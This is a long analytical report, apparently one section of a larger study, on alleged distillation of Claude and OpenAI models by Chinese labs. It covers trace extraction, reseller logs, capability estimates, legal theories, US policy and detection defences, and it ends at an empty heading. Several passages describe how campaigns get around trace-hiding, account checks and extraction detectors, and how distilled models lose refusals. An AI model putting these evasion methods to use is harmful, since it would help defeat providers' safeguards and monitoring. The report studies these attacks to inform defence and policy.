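In the advisory, the agencies also say that Moonshot trained a newer model, Kimi K3, on a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who builds open models, argues in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that Fable 5 probably came too late to affect Kimi K3. Anthropic announced on 30 June that it would restore customers' access to Fable 5 after a period of US export controls, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July, according to ignacyr (2026) in *Being Second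 Best In the AGI Race Just Got Way Cheaper*. Anthropic's September report links Moonshot mostly to Opus, an older line of Claude models, and describes only one attempt to distill Fable, by Zhipu.

Most of the activity that OpenAI reported also came after Kimi K3's release, so it can't explain that model's performance. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said at the time that it was too early to tell whether Moonshot had trained on OpenAI's outputs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s Brockman Says Kimi K3 Is ‘Pretty Good,’ Won’t Confirm Distillation*. He said this hours after a White House official accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation.

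Kimi K3 reportedly identified itself as Claude 15% of the time. This is good evidence that its training data contained text from Claude, but not that Moonshot itself collected that text. A model can pick up another model's answers from the web, as DeepSeek's account shows, or from conversations that someone else recorded.

### Why reasoning traces are the main target

OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* notes that extracting a model's hidden reasoning can help others reproduce its capabilities. Reasoning is also among the most expensive abilities to develop, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese research details distillation for military use*, so a copier who obtains the reasoning traces saves a lot of money.

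*The Distillation Game* (2026) measures the effect of training on traces. It compares a 3-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on traces from three commercial models with a copy trained only on questions and final answers. The table gives accuracy on school word problems (GSM8K) and harder competition problems (MATH).

| Training of the student | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8% | 1.0% |
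| Questions and answers only | 3.4% | 11.3% |
| Traces from Gemini 3 Flash Preview | 51.8% | 12.1% |
| Traces from Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.6% | 16.3% |
| Traces from GPT-5.4 mini | 54.8% | 14.8% |

Traces added about 50 percentage points to what answers alone achieved on the school problems, but only 1 to 5 points on the competition problems. The untrained model's starting scores were so close to zero that it may not have been writing out solutions at all, in which case part of the large gain came from learning to do so. The student learned less from summaries of the traces than from the full traces, but the summaries were still useful.

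Developers now often hide or summarise their models' reasoning to make this kind of training harder. Anthropic and OpenAI both say some campaigns got around those protections and the limits on who may open an account. One lab made more than twelve thousand test requests to find out what would work. Nearly all failed, but it used the few that succeeded in a larger campaign.

### Conversations bought from resellers

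A company can also obtain a model's answers without querying it, by buying logs of other people's conversations. Claude and ChatGPT are officially unavailable in mainland China, where grey-market resellers supply them. Uren reports that customers pay as much as 70% to 90% less than the official price. The resellers keep prices low partly by using free trial credits, sharing one subscription among several people and sometimes substituting a cheaper model. Some also record their customers' conversations and sell the logs to companies that train models.

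According to Anthropic, SenseTime bought such logs from data vendors, and MiniMax set up its own reseller through a shell company. The reseller offered only models from Anthropic and OpenAI, none from MiniMax itself, and Anthropic infers that its purpose was to collect conversations.

A company that buys logs does not have to pay the provider for queries, because other people have already submitted and paid for them. The provider sees ordinary questions from thousands of students, programmers and small businesses, many of whom do not know that anyone is saving the answers. Uren therefore expects US efforts to disrupt the trade to have little effect.

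Logs also have disadvantages. The buyer cannot choose the questions, and if the provider hides the model's reasoning, ordinary conversations do not include it. Anthropic says that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Xiaomi instead sent their own users' conversations to Claude and kept its responses for training. Moonshot and DeepSeek also passed some of the responses on to customers who believed they were using a Chinese model. This gave the companies free, realistic questions, but it exposed those customers' data to Anthropic, including company documents, login details and surveillance records.

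### From exchanges to capability

These counts don't measure how much a model learned. Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 customer requests to Claude in ten days, but Anthropic says only that Moonshot saved at least a portion of the exchanges. Zhipu accounted for over 3 million exchanges in ten days, mostly to clean up reasoning traces it had already collected. DeepSeek's requests in the February report included grading answers and rewording replies on politically sensitive subjects. All of these uses can help a developer, but they are very different from training a student model on 3 million new solutions.

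*How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Lambert's response to the February report in Interconnects, estimates how many tokens the exchanges contained. If each exchange had 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, Moonshot and MiniMax together collected 150 billion to 400 billion. Lambert thinks that is enough to meaningfully improve a model's later training. By comparison, the fine-tuning set for Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, had 20 billion tokens.

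Under the same assumption, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would come to between 1.5 trillion and 3.8 trillion tokens, or 75 to 190 times the Olmo 3 set, so Alibaba probably did not use most of them as fine-tuning examples. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would come to between 1.5 billion and 3.8 billion tokens. Lambert calls the effect of these exchanges negligible, yet DeepSeek needed only about 4 billion tokens to distil R1 into smaller models with excellent results. The choice of questions and the quality of the answers evidently matter much more than the number of tokens.

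#### Estimates of the gain

*Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, gives the best independent estimate of how much more computing power a developer would need to match a distilled model's scores without distillation. When DeepSeek distilled R1 into Qwen models, the estimated saving in pretraining compute was several-fold on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and well over a hundredfold on MATH. These figures differ too much for either to represent a model's general ability.

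Epoch AI then looked for cases that covered a wider range of tasks. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training, so it accounts for at most a sixfold saving. On many tests, OpenAI's smaller models do almost as well as the larger models it distilled them from, though not on tests that require a lot of factual knowledge. From this patchy evidence, Epoch AI tentatively concludes that distillation could reduce the computing power needed severalfold, but probably not tenfold. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, so by this estimate distillation would narrow the gap but not close it.

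Smaller students also lose more, and the loss depends on the subject:

| Model | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, 32 billion parameters | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 7 billion | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter copy scores 22 points below R1 on the science questions, but a developer who reported only the mathematics scores would make it look almost as good.

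These experiments are cleaner than any a competitor could run on Claude, because outsiders receive a mixture of traces, summaries and ordinary answers. Anthropic says its own research found "significant uplift" from distillation in programming, reasoning and using software tools, with fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. It has not published the size of the gain or details of the experiments, so its statement adds little to Epoch AI's estimate.

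#### How much the Chinese labs depend on it

Even a large saving would not show that the labs would stall without American models. The sceptics mostly address this second question. Beren (2026), who works at the AI company Zyphra, argues in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* that developers mainly use distilled examples to give a model a start in reasoning. The larger gains come afterwards from reinforcement learning, when the model learns from its own attempts at problems with checkable answers. DeepSeek had already trained one version of R1 with no starting examples at all, which worked, though less efficiently. (Zyphra also distils from other companies' models, so Beren knows the practice first-hand but has a stake in defending it.)

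Lambert agrees that fine-tuning on another model's answers is only the first stage of a long process, and thinks this stage contributes a shrinking share of the final performance. He also points out that the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Open developers have had trouble using the most capable models in their training, and smaller ones have sometimes worked better.

CNAS makes the strongest opposing case. Its analysts describe four uses for an American model's outputs: generating new training examples, providing reasoning traces, cleaning data, and grading answers during reinforcement learning. Grading weakens Beren's distinction, because a lab can use Claude to supply the rewards even when its own model makes all the attempts. Lambert replies that this grading is messy and that the reported samples were very small. His reply was fair for the 150,000 exchanges that Anthropic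 attributed to DeepSeek in February, but it is harder to maintain for 12.1 million in two weeks, even if only a minority involved grading.

CNAS also argues that well-run companies in a fiercely competitive market would not put so much effort into distillation if it brought no benefit. This is persuasive, but the benefit could simply be that distillation costs less than the alternatives, given a discount of 70% or more. That is a much weaker claim than the agencies' claim that distillation is the "core" of a strategy.

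The main alternative is to pay experts to solve problems and write down their reasoning, on which American developers spend billions of dollars. CNAS considers this industry less developed in China and sees that as a sign that Chinese labs may depend on distillation. Beren does not know how large the industry is there but argues that it could grow quickly if the labs needed it, because China has plenty of experts. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* predicts that losing access would be a temporary setback, worst for independent labs and milder for large technology companies with their own data. On the evidence so far, that seems more likely than a collapse, but nobody has been able to test it.

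A proper test of distillation's effect would require training the same Chinese model twice, with and without the distilled data. CNAS estimates that this would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, and no outsider has the model or the data. Published scores don't settle the question either. Chinese models come closer to American ones in programming and science than in abstract puzzles. Distillation of programming and science skills would explain this pattern, but so would more work on those skills by the Chinese developers.

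The history of the gap is also inconclusive. Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, according to Epoch AI. On Epoch AI's index of general ability, which SCSP uses, the gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025, when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November. Of the campaigns that the US agencies date individually, only DeepSeek's had begun by January 2025, so the gap was narrowest before most of the reported distillation. The gap might have widened further without distillation, and SCSP warns that the scores cannot be used to separate the labs' own engineering from what they copied.

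Sources disagree about whether tests of particular skills provide evidence of distillation. Kimi K3 did much worse than American models at exploiting security flaws, and The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats this as support for the distillation allegations. In April, a White House memorandum had likewise claimed that distilled models match the originals only on selected tests. Lebovic (2026) disputes this in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, citing the cybersecurity skills of Zhipu's GLM 5.1. A weak result in this field is poor evidence of copying, since any developer that is behind would get one. It might also reflect the American models' safeguards, since Anthropic says Zhipu gave up trying to distil Fable's cybersecurity skills because of them.

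### Whether safeguards carry over

Anthropic wrote in February that distilled models were "unlikely to retain" the safeguards of the originals. By September, it was stating flatly that Claude's safeguards do not transfer. It added, again without giving figures, that in its own experiments a distilled model could help with dangerous biological or cyber tasks even when the training exchanges contained little about those subjects.

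Whether a student model inherits its teacher's safeguards depends on the kind of safeguard. Providers use separate programs to screen requests, and they check who is opening an account. A student cannot inherit these controls because they are not part of the teacher model. If the developer publishes the student's parameters, as many Chinese labs do, anyone can run the student without such controls.

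A model's own habit of refusing harmful requests is different because it appears in the text. A student can learn to refuse if its training data contains refusals, as Gudibande and colleagues' surrogates picked up some of ChatGPT's caution. A company collecting solutions to programming problems has little reason to ask questions that Claude would refuse, and will probably discard any refusals it gets. The claim is too strong as a general rule, but it may well describe these campaigns.

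Developers can also add their own safeguards. DeepSeek's paper on R1 describes a separate risk-control system and reports tests of how well the model resists attempts to bypass its safety training. A distilled model's safety therefore depends heavily on what its developer does after distillation, which the number of exchanges does not measure.

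## Whether training on a model's outputs violates its owner's rights

Members of the US Congress call large-scale distillation theft, which implies that the developer owns what the copier took. The developer argues that the law protects the investment that went into a model's behaviour, that the copier took this behaviour without permission, and that the law should therefore treat the copying as taking property.

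Lack of permission is usually the easiest thing for an owner to show, because the large providers' terms forbid training competing models on their outputs. The claims about investment and property are weaker. Even *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race* (Hansen, 2026), which calls for new legislation, accepts that American law does not explicitly forbid distillation. An owner has to rely on laws written for other purposes, and whether most of those apply depends on how the copier obtained the model's answers.

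### Whether investment creates a right

US copyright law does not protect a work just because it took money and effort to make. In *Feist v. Rural Telephone* (1991), a publisher had copied another company's telephone listings, including four false entries planted to catch copiers. The Supreme Court still ruled for the copier because an alphabetical list of names and numbers has no original expression, however much work went into it.

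The copying in *Bonito Boats v. Thunder Craft* (1989) is closer to distillation. A boatbuilder could use a competitor's finished hull to make a mould, then produce the same hull without paying to design it. Florida banned this, but the Supreme Court struck down the ban because it conflicted with federal patent law, which leaves people free to copy unpatented products on public sale. Congress could still restrict such copying. In 1998 it created a special right in hull designs, and it could do the same for models.

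Chinese courts have been more willing to protect investment directly. Douyin, the company behind the Chinese version of TikTok, built a model that applies special effects to pictures of people, and a competitor, Yiruike, used the model's structure and parameters in its own app, B612. On 31 March 2025, the Beijing Intellectual Property Court upheld a judgment against Yiruike. The lawyer Aaron Wininger reports in National Law Review's *Artificial Intelligence Models Can Be Protected with the Anti-Unfair Competition Law* (2025) that the court rejected copyright protection and relied instead on the general clause of China's Anti-Unfair Competition Law. The court found that Yiruike had broken the industry's recognised business ethics and harmed both Douyin and consumers.

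This ruling does not settle whether distillation is lawful in China, because Yiruike used Douyin's actual parameters, whereas a surrogate has its own parameters. In a more relevant Chinese case, which Mondaq summarises, the defendant's software scraped product data from an online marketplace. The court held that the marketplace had rights in the data because it had invested heavily in collecting and processing it, and that the scraping raised the marketplace's costs and diverted its customers. A developer could make a similar argument against someone who collects its model's answers in bulk.

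China's revised unfair-competition law, in force since October 2025, also forbids businesses to use fraud or get around technical protections to obtain or use data that another business lawfully holds. If the American accusations are true, several of the Chinese labs' campaigns might fit that description. However, a provider that refuses to serve China could find it hard to convince a Chinese court that it had lost business there.

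The European Union gives people who invest in databases a special right, but its Court of Justice held in 2004 that the right covers investment in gathering and checking existing data, not in creating new data. A language model creates its answers, so the right probably does not apply to them.

### Copyright in the answers

US copyright requires a human author. A federal appeals court confirmed this in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* (2025), a case about a picture that the applicant said a machine had made on its own. The US Copyright Office concluded in the same year that prompts alone do not give a person enough control over the result to be its author. An ordinary answer from Claude or ChatGPT therefore probably has no copyright owner in the United States, unless it repeats a protected work or a person has added something original. Even if the answer were copyrighted, the developer probably would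 not own it, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms transfer any rights they have in the output to the customer.

The law is less clear in the United Kingdom. Its 1988 copyright act protects some works that a computer generates without a human author, and treats whoever made the necessary arrangements as the author. That could be the developer who built the model or the customer who wrote the prompt. The government consulted in 2024 on abolishing this rule.

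An owner with a valid copyright would still have to show that the student model copied protected expression. The US Copyright Act excludes ideas, methods and systems from protection. A student model that learns to check its arithmetic from a teacher's worked solution has learned a method. The owner has a better case if the student can repeat long passages of the teacher's text.

In November 2025, two European courts considered whether a model can be a copy of its training material. A Munich court held that OpenAI's models contained copies of song lyrics that they had memorised and could reproduce. The High Court in London held that Stability AI's image model was not an infringing copy of Getty's photographs because it did not store them. These cases suggest that a surrogate is most at risk of being held to be a copy when it has memorised particular answers, which is not usually a competitor's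 aim in distillation.

Patents offer even narrower protection. An owner could rely on one only if the copier used the specific method the patent covers, and in *Recentive v. Fox* (2025) a US appeals court rejected patents that merely applied standard machine learning to a new field.

### Secrets behind a public service

A trade secret is information that has value because competitors do not know it, and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. A commercial model's parameters easily qualify, but its ordinary answers do not because any customer can see them.

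The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 prohibits acquiring a trade secret by "improper means", which include theft and misrepresentation. It explicitly permits reverse engineering, or studying a product to work out how it was made. A customer who studies a model's answers can therefore argue that they only reverse-engineered it.

*Compulife v. Newman* limits that defence. Compulife had a secret database of life-insurance prices and a public website where anyone could get free quotes from it. Its competitors hired someone to run a program that requested more than 43 million quotes, covering every possible combination of personal details in two postal areas. A lower court found no misappropriation because the quotes were public. In 2020, the appeals court disagreed, reasoning that a person could look up quotes by hand without taking the secret, but that using a program to collect more than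 anyone could by hand might be improper. In 2024, it upheld a finding that the competitors had misappropriated the database.

Developers could cite *Compulife* because 16 million requests to Claude, like the scraping in that case, could not be made by hand. But Compulife's quotes came from its secret database, so anyone who collected enough of them had a large part of it. Claude's answers, even millions of them, contain none of the model's parameters. To apply *Compulife* to those answers, a court would have to accept that the secret is something like the model's general ability, which paying customers already see.

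Hidden reasoning traces are a much better candidate for trade secret protection than the outputs users see. Providers withhold them, they are valuable to competitors, and an attacker who gets them by trickery has the secret itself. Some facts about a model's structure could also qualify, such as the two widths that OpenAI asked Carlini and colleagues not to publish. These researchers had OpenAI's permission to extract the widths, but a competitor who did so using false accounts would be in a weaker legal position.

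The EU's 2016 trade-secrets directive also permits reverse engineering, including by someone who lawfully holds the product and has no valid duty to refrain. A customer's contract could therefore affect the trade-secret claim as well.

### Contracts and the people they bind

Under contract law, the owner must prove that the customer agreed not to use the answers in a certain way, but need not prove that it owns them. OpenAI and Anthropic both forbid customers to train competing models without permission. A US appeals court enforced a similar restriction in *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), where a customer bought a telephone directory on disc and put the listings online. The listings had no copyright under *Feist*, but the customer had accepted a licence that banned commercial use.

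Other courts have been less willing to enforce a contract against copying when the plaintiff does not own the copyright. The lyrics website Genius, whose terms forbade commercial copying, marked some lyrics with a pattern of straight and curly apostrophes that spelled "red handed" in Morse code, and the pattern appeared in Google's search results. An appeals court still rejected Genius's contract claim in 2022, because songwriters and publishers owned the lyrics and the Copyright Act overrides state-law claims that are essentially about copying. Courts have not settled how that rule applies to text with no author.

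A contract binds only the people who accept it. If someone uses ChatGPT through a reseller and the reseller sells the conversation, the company that buys it may never have agreed to OpenAI's terms. OpenAI could sue that company for interfering with its contracts, but would generally have to show that the company knew about the terms and helped cause the breach.

It can also be hard to find the person who made the contract. Uren describes intermediaries who create false identity documents to open accounts for Chinese users. If a provider demands verification in person, the intermediaries recruit real people in low-income countries to complete it. The account holder may be someone with little money and no direct link to the company that trains on the model's answers.

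### False accounts and blocked users

The main US law on computer access is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which prohibits using a computer without authorisation or beyond what the authorisation covers. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police officer searched a licence-plate database for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken this law, because his job gave him access to the database and the law does not cover misusing information a person is entitled to obtain. A customer with a valid account who trains a surrogate is in a similar position.

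Copying a model's outputs is more likely to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act after the provider has revoked the copier's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), an appeals court held that a company violated the act by continuing to collect data after Facebook had told it to stop and blocked its IP addresses. A lab that opens new accounts under false names after a ban is in a similar position. A violation is easier to show when someone uses stolen credentials, because they never had permission.

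Using false names is less certain to violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act by itself, but it can strengthen other claims. LinkedIn failed to persuade an appeals court that the analytics company hiQ had probably violated the Act by scraping public profiles. The trial court later found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, partly because hiQ's contractors had created fake accounts, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment.

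A lab that lies to get access to a model might also be committing criminal fraud. The Supreme Court ruled in *Kousisis v. United States* (2025) that someone who uses a material lie to obtain money or property can be guilty of fraud even without meaning to cause the victim a financial loss. Paying full price for access would therefore not be a complete defence. Prosecutors would still have to persuade a court that a model's answers count as property, a question that copyright law leaves unanswered.

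### Three copiers

Suppose a start-up opens an account with a model provider in its own name, pays for a million answers and trains a rival model on them. The start-up has broken its contract, so the provider can close the account and sue, though it may have trouble proving how much money the rival model cost it. The provider would probably lose claims for copyright infringement and unauthorized computer access. A trade-secret claim would also be difficult, because the start-up collected only what the service openly sells.

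If the start-up instead used hundreds of false identities after a ban and tricked the model into outputting its hidden reasoning, it would face serious claims under all the theories except copyright. The two surrogates might be equally good, but US law treats the cases so differently because it mostly regulates how people get information and has few rules about who owns a model's behaviour.

A company that buys logs of other people's conversations is harder to hold liable, because it has accepted no terms and used none of the provider's computers. Ordinary answers are unlikely to be trade secrets. Logs that contain hidden traces could make the buyer liable, because the Defend Trade Secrets Act also covers anyone who acquires a secret and has reason to know that somebody obtained it improperly. A discount of 70% or more and a seller with thousands of accounts would be useful evidence that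 the buyer had reason to know. A company that set up the reseller itself, as Anthropic says MiniMax did, could not credibly claim to be an innocent buyer.

The customers whose conversations the reseller sold may have better claims than the provider. They wrote the prompts, so they may own the copyright in the longer ones. The conversations may also include their personal data or their employers' confidential documents.

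In split learning, a server that trains a pseudo-client might break no law. Suppose a technology company uses PCAT to replace a hospital's layers and stops paying the hospital. The company ran only its own layers, on its own examples, so it did not gain unauthorised access to a computer. It copied none of the hospital's parameters or text. The hospital's layers are secret, but the company never saw them, and it would argue that it built the pseudo-client by reverse engineering, using layers it lawfully held.

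The hospital's position therefore depends heavily on its agreement with the company. A clause that protects only patient data would not obviously cover this attack, because PCAT can work without the hospital's scans. The hospital would need a clause that forbids training a substitute for its layers during or after the project. It could also demand joint ownership of the server's layers, or a share of revenue that continues whether or not the company still needs the hospital's smashed data. The revenue share may be the most useful option, since the hospital may never find out about the attack.

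### Whether a stronger right would be fair

Companies have long bought rival products and learned from them. In *Bonito Boats*, the US Supreme Court treated this as a normal part of competition. US patent law gives inventors a temporary monopoly only if they disclose the invention. A right in a model's behaviour would give developers similar protection without requiring them to disclose anything.

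Supporters of stronger protection reply that distillation makes copying so cheap that it could discourage the original investment. *Bipartisan bill would develop federal guidance for distillation attacks* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Representative Pat Harrigan as saying that China can stay six to twelve months behind the United States for "5 to 10% of the spend". That implies spending 10 to 20 times less, which looks like too large a saving compared with Epoch AI's estimate for computing power. American developers have also kept investing enormous sums throughout the reported campaigns. This weakens the case for a new property right, although it doesn't show that copying is harmless.

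Critics also say the developers are demanding a protection they denied to others. The developers trained their models on books, articles and songs without permission, and many defend this as fair use, an exception in US copyright law. Law360's *Anthropic Pilfered Elvis Presley Songs To Train AI, Suit Says* reports a claim for nearly $50 million over the lyrics of 274 songs. The company behind Grok faces three suits over allegedly pirated books, according to Law360's *Grok Draws 3 Copyright Suits Over AI Training With Books*.

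Developers can consistently defend training on other people's work while objecting when rivals train on their models' outputs, but only by giving up some of the argument about investment. In *Bartz v. Anthropic* (2025), a federal judge held that training Claude on books was fair use but that keeping a library of pirated copies was not, and Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle. Anthropic can likewise object to how its rivals obtained Claude's answers, but it cannot easily argue that learning from someone's expensive work is wrong in itself.

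Developers could also argue that a surrogate competes directly with its teacher, while a chatbot does not replace the novels it was trained on. Courts consider competition when they assess fair use. In *Thomson Reuters v. Ross* (2025), a judge rejected a fair-use defence from a company that had trained a rival legal search tool on Thomson Reuters' material; the company appealed. Authors answer that language models compete with them too, and the judge in *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025) took that possibility seriously even though he ruled for Meta on the evidence before him. Fair use is a defence to copyright infringement, so the comparison helps a developer only if copyright protects its model's answers.

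A general prohibition on training with another model's output could also apply to people who never intended to copy anyone. Anyone who trains on web pages will collect some chatbot answers, and Gudibande and colleagues studied imitation using conversations posted online. The prohibition would make both activities risky, while a rule against fraud or evading a ban would affect neither. The narrower rule seems better on the present evidence because it targets the conduct developers complain about most and does not require tracing the source of every answer in a training set.

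### The US government's response

The US government has mostly treated distillation as a national security issue rather than a property issue. The table lists the main measures and their status.

| Measure | Effect | Status |
|---|---|---|
| White House memorandum NSTM-4 | shares information with developers and promises to "explore" penalties | issued 23 April 2026 |
| H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act | identifies foreign copiers and authorises sanctions | approved by a House committee in April, not law by mid-November |
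| AI Cyber Defense Act | directs NIST to write voluntary guidance | announced 22 October |
| Adding DeepSeek to the Entity List | exporters would need a licence to supply it with controlled technology | approved by an interagency panel in 2025, on hold in June 2026 |

The memorandum accuses organisations based mainly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" but imposes no penalties. A day later, the State Department reportedly told US diplomats to warn other governments, according to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*. The memorandum also promises to help developers coordinate their defences. Developers have been cautious about coordinating because competition law can restrict what rivals tell one another. Just Security recommends official guidance that would let them share details of fraudulent accounts.

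H.R. 8283 would go further. The committee amended the bill before approving it 43–0 (The Lobby, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026). The version as introduced (U.S. Congress, *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*, 2026) defines an extraction attack as taking a closed model's capabilities, without authorisation, to train or improve another model. The copier must have bypassed access controls, used false credentials or broken terms that specifically prohibit such training. Officials could infer the copier's purpose from the number, pattern and timing of the queries. They would publish a list of attackers, and the president could freeze the attackers' property in the United States.

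That definition covers a foreign start-up that uses its real name but breaks the provider's terms, so each provider's terms would partly determine whom the definition covers. It covers foreign copiers anywhere, not only in China, and could in principle include a university in an allied country. American copiers are exempt. A company that only buys logs appears to fall outside the definition because it submits no queries, although a foreign reseller that knowingly gives banned users access to a service could face sanctions. The split-learning server also falls outside it because the hospital does not offer its layers through an API. The bill gives model owners no new right to sue.

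Industry groups worry about the cost to cloud companies, which would have to screen their customers, and about American businesses that have built products on Chinese open models. Just Security considers these concerns legitimate but still supports the bill, partly because the assessment it requires would show how much each lab depends on distillation. The Congressional Budget Office (2026) found that the bill's mandate on private companies would cost less than the threshold set by federal law. The bill will lapse if it has not become law by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

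The AI Cyber Defense Act is much milder. NIST would first have to define a distillation attack and distinguish it from the ordinary sharing that supports open models, then recommend voluntary defences against attacks by groups from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

The Entity List is the measure most likely to hurt a Chinese lab, because it could restrict the lab's supply of American chips. *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (Global Times, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the administration held off listing DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid a dispute with Beijing. The White House's accusation against Moonshot in July did not lead to a listing either. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found that the government had listed no Chinese model developer over distillation by mid-October.

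On 24 November, the Commerce Department added Apex, a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba, to its export blacklist. *U.S. Adds Alibaba-Linked Firm and Megaspeed Entities to Export Blacklist* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that the stated reason was the risk that Apex would divert advanced chips to unauthorised users. The listing is therefore not a penalty for distilling Claude. Alibaba denies that Apex diverted any chips and says it will contest the decision, according to *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026).

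## Detecting, hindering and proving extraction

An owner who wants to sue someone for copying a model first has to detect the copying and then prove it. Some technical defences help with this, while others are meant to make copying less worthwhile.

| Aim | What the owner does | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | looks for signs of extraction in the incoming queries | share of attacks caught, and share of honest traffic wrongly flagged |
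| Hindering | changes the answers so that a surrogate learns less from them | how much worse the surrogate gets, and how much worse the service gets for customers |
| Proof | tests a suspect model for signs that it learned from the owner's | share of copies identified, and share of independent models wrongly accused |

Detecting, hindering and proving extraction are separate goals, and a defence can achieve one without helping with the others. A watermark, for example, may identify a surrogate model without making it any less useful to the person who trained it.

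### Finding extraction among ordinary queries

PRADA (2019), an early detector for image classifiers, measured how far each new query was from the same account's earlier ones. For ordinary photographs, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Attackers at the time often sent artificial variants of a few starting images, as Papernot and colleagues did, and the distances between these variants did not fit the curve.

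In *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks*, Liu, Guo and Dong (2026) tested the original version of PRADA on text queries. PRADA flagged 51.6% of honest users and 49.0% of attackers, so it could not distinguish between them.

Their own detector examines a window of 1,500 queries, which can come from one account or many. One question about diabetes is not suspicious, but 1,500 queries with an unusual mix of subjects might be. A sentence encoder turns each query into a list of numbers, and queries with similar meanings get similar lists. A function $k$ scores the similarity of two lists from 0 to 1. The detector then compares the new window $X$ with a batch $Y$ of past ordinary traffic, using a statistic called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

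$$\mathrm{MMD}^2 = \overline{k(X,X)} + \overline{k(Y,Y)} - 2\,\overline{k(X,Y)},$$

where the bars are averages over pairs of queries. Suppose the average similarity is 0.60 within the new window, 0.50 within the past traffic and 0.45 between the two. The result is 0.60 + 0.50 − 0.90, or 0.20. If the new window were just more ordinary traffic, all three averages would be about the same and the result would be close to zero.

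The null hypothesis is that the window has the same mix of queries as past traffic. To measure what scores chance alone produces, the detector compares many pairs of batches from past traffic and sets the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of the pairs stay below. That should give false alarms on about 5% of honest windows, but the measured rate was only 0.3%. The rate is probably lower because the detector averages each new window's score over 20 reference batches, which removes some of the random variation.

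The table compares it with adapted versions of older methods. Mahalanobis distance measures how far queries are from the centre of ordinary traffic, and SEAT looks for pairs of very similar queries.

| Detector | False alarms | Caught, 5% of window is attack | Caught, 10% | Caught, all of window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 0.3% | 59.0% | 93.7% | 100% |
| Mahalanobis | 14.2% | 70.5% | 83.2% | 100% |
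| SEAT | 13.6% | 31.7% | 64.5% | 100% |
| PRADA | 7.3% | 18.9% | 25.4% | 77.8% |

Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, a provider that checks 10,000 windows a day would get about 30 false alarms a day. If ten of the windows contained real attacks and the detector caught them all, three-quarters of its alarms would still be false. When a window mixes many accounts, the provider also can't tell from an alarm which of them to block.

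The honest windows in these tests came from the same collections as the reference traffic, so they do not show what happens to an honest customer with unusual needs, such as a publisher summarising 50,000 articles or a university testing the model on thousands of exam questions. Wang and colleagues point out that heavy legitimate use and distributed extraction can overlap in both volume and content. Providers therefore set cautious thresholds to avoid flagging honest customers, which lets some attacks through.

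The detector also needs reference traffic free of attack queries. When Liu and colleagues made 5% of the reference queries attack queries, false alarms rose to 62.7%, and the detector caught only 0.3% of windows with the same share of attack queries. A provider whose logs already contain queries from a large distillation campaign could easily have this problem.

An attacker can choose less conspicuous queries, but this makes the surrogate less accurate. In one test, it lowered detection from 84% to 70% when attack queries made up 5% of the window, but also lowered the surrogate's accuracy from 76.4% to 67.4%.

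### Withholding scores and reasoning

Wang and colleagues propose Caliber, a less drastic defence than returning only hard labels. It adds random noise to the logits before returning scores to accounts that the provider suspects.

The wildlife photograph has logits of 5 for fox, 3 for dog and 1 for deer. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, fox still scores above dog 92% of the time. At a standard deviation of 2, this falls to 76%. The same noise would hardly affect a model whose top two logits usually differ by 20, so Caliber measures noise relative to the median gap between a model's top two logits. The provider chooses how much accuracy a suspected account should keep, and a fitted curve gives the noise required. With a curve fitted to each model, the average error was between 0.6% and 1.4% of the target.

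An attacker could try to remove the noise by repeating a query and averaging the results. Sending a query sixteen times would cut the standard deviation to a quarter, but would cost sixteen times as much. The provider can block this by always adding the same noise for the same input. Wang and colleagues proved a minimum number of queries for recovering one input's logits, but they note that this doesn't bound the number needed to train a whole surrogate, which can combine information from many inputs. In their experiments, the surrogate's accuracy generally decreased in line with the chosen setting.

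They argue that a provider can flag accounts more freely when the penalty is noise instead of a ban. That is questionable from the customer's side, because a mistakenly banned customer can complain, while one who receives noisy scores may act on wrong answers without knowing anything has changed.

For language models, the reasoning trace is the more valuable thing to withhold. OpenAI hid the raw reasoning of its o1 model in 2024, partly for competitive advantage, by its own account. Hiding traces can remove much of what a student model would learn, at least on simple mathematics, and showing summaries instead removes part of it. Hartman, Choraria and colleagues (2026) object in *Hiding in Plain Sight* that summaries can introduce errors and obscure important steps, which gives users less reason to trust the answer.

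### Antidistillation sampling

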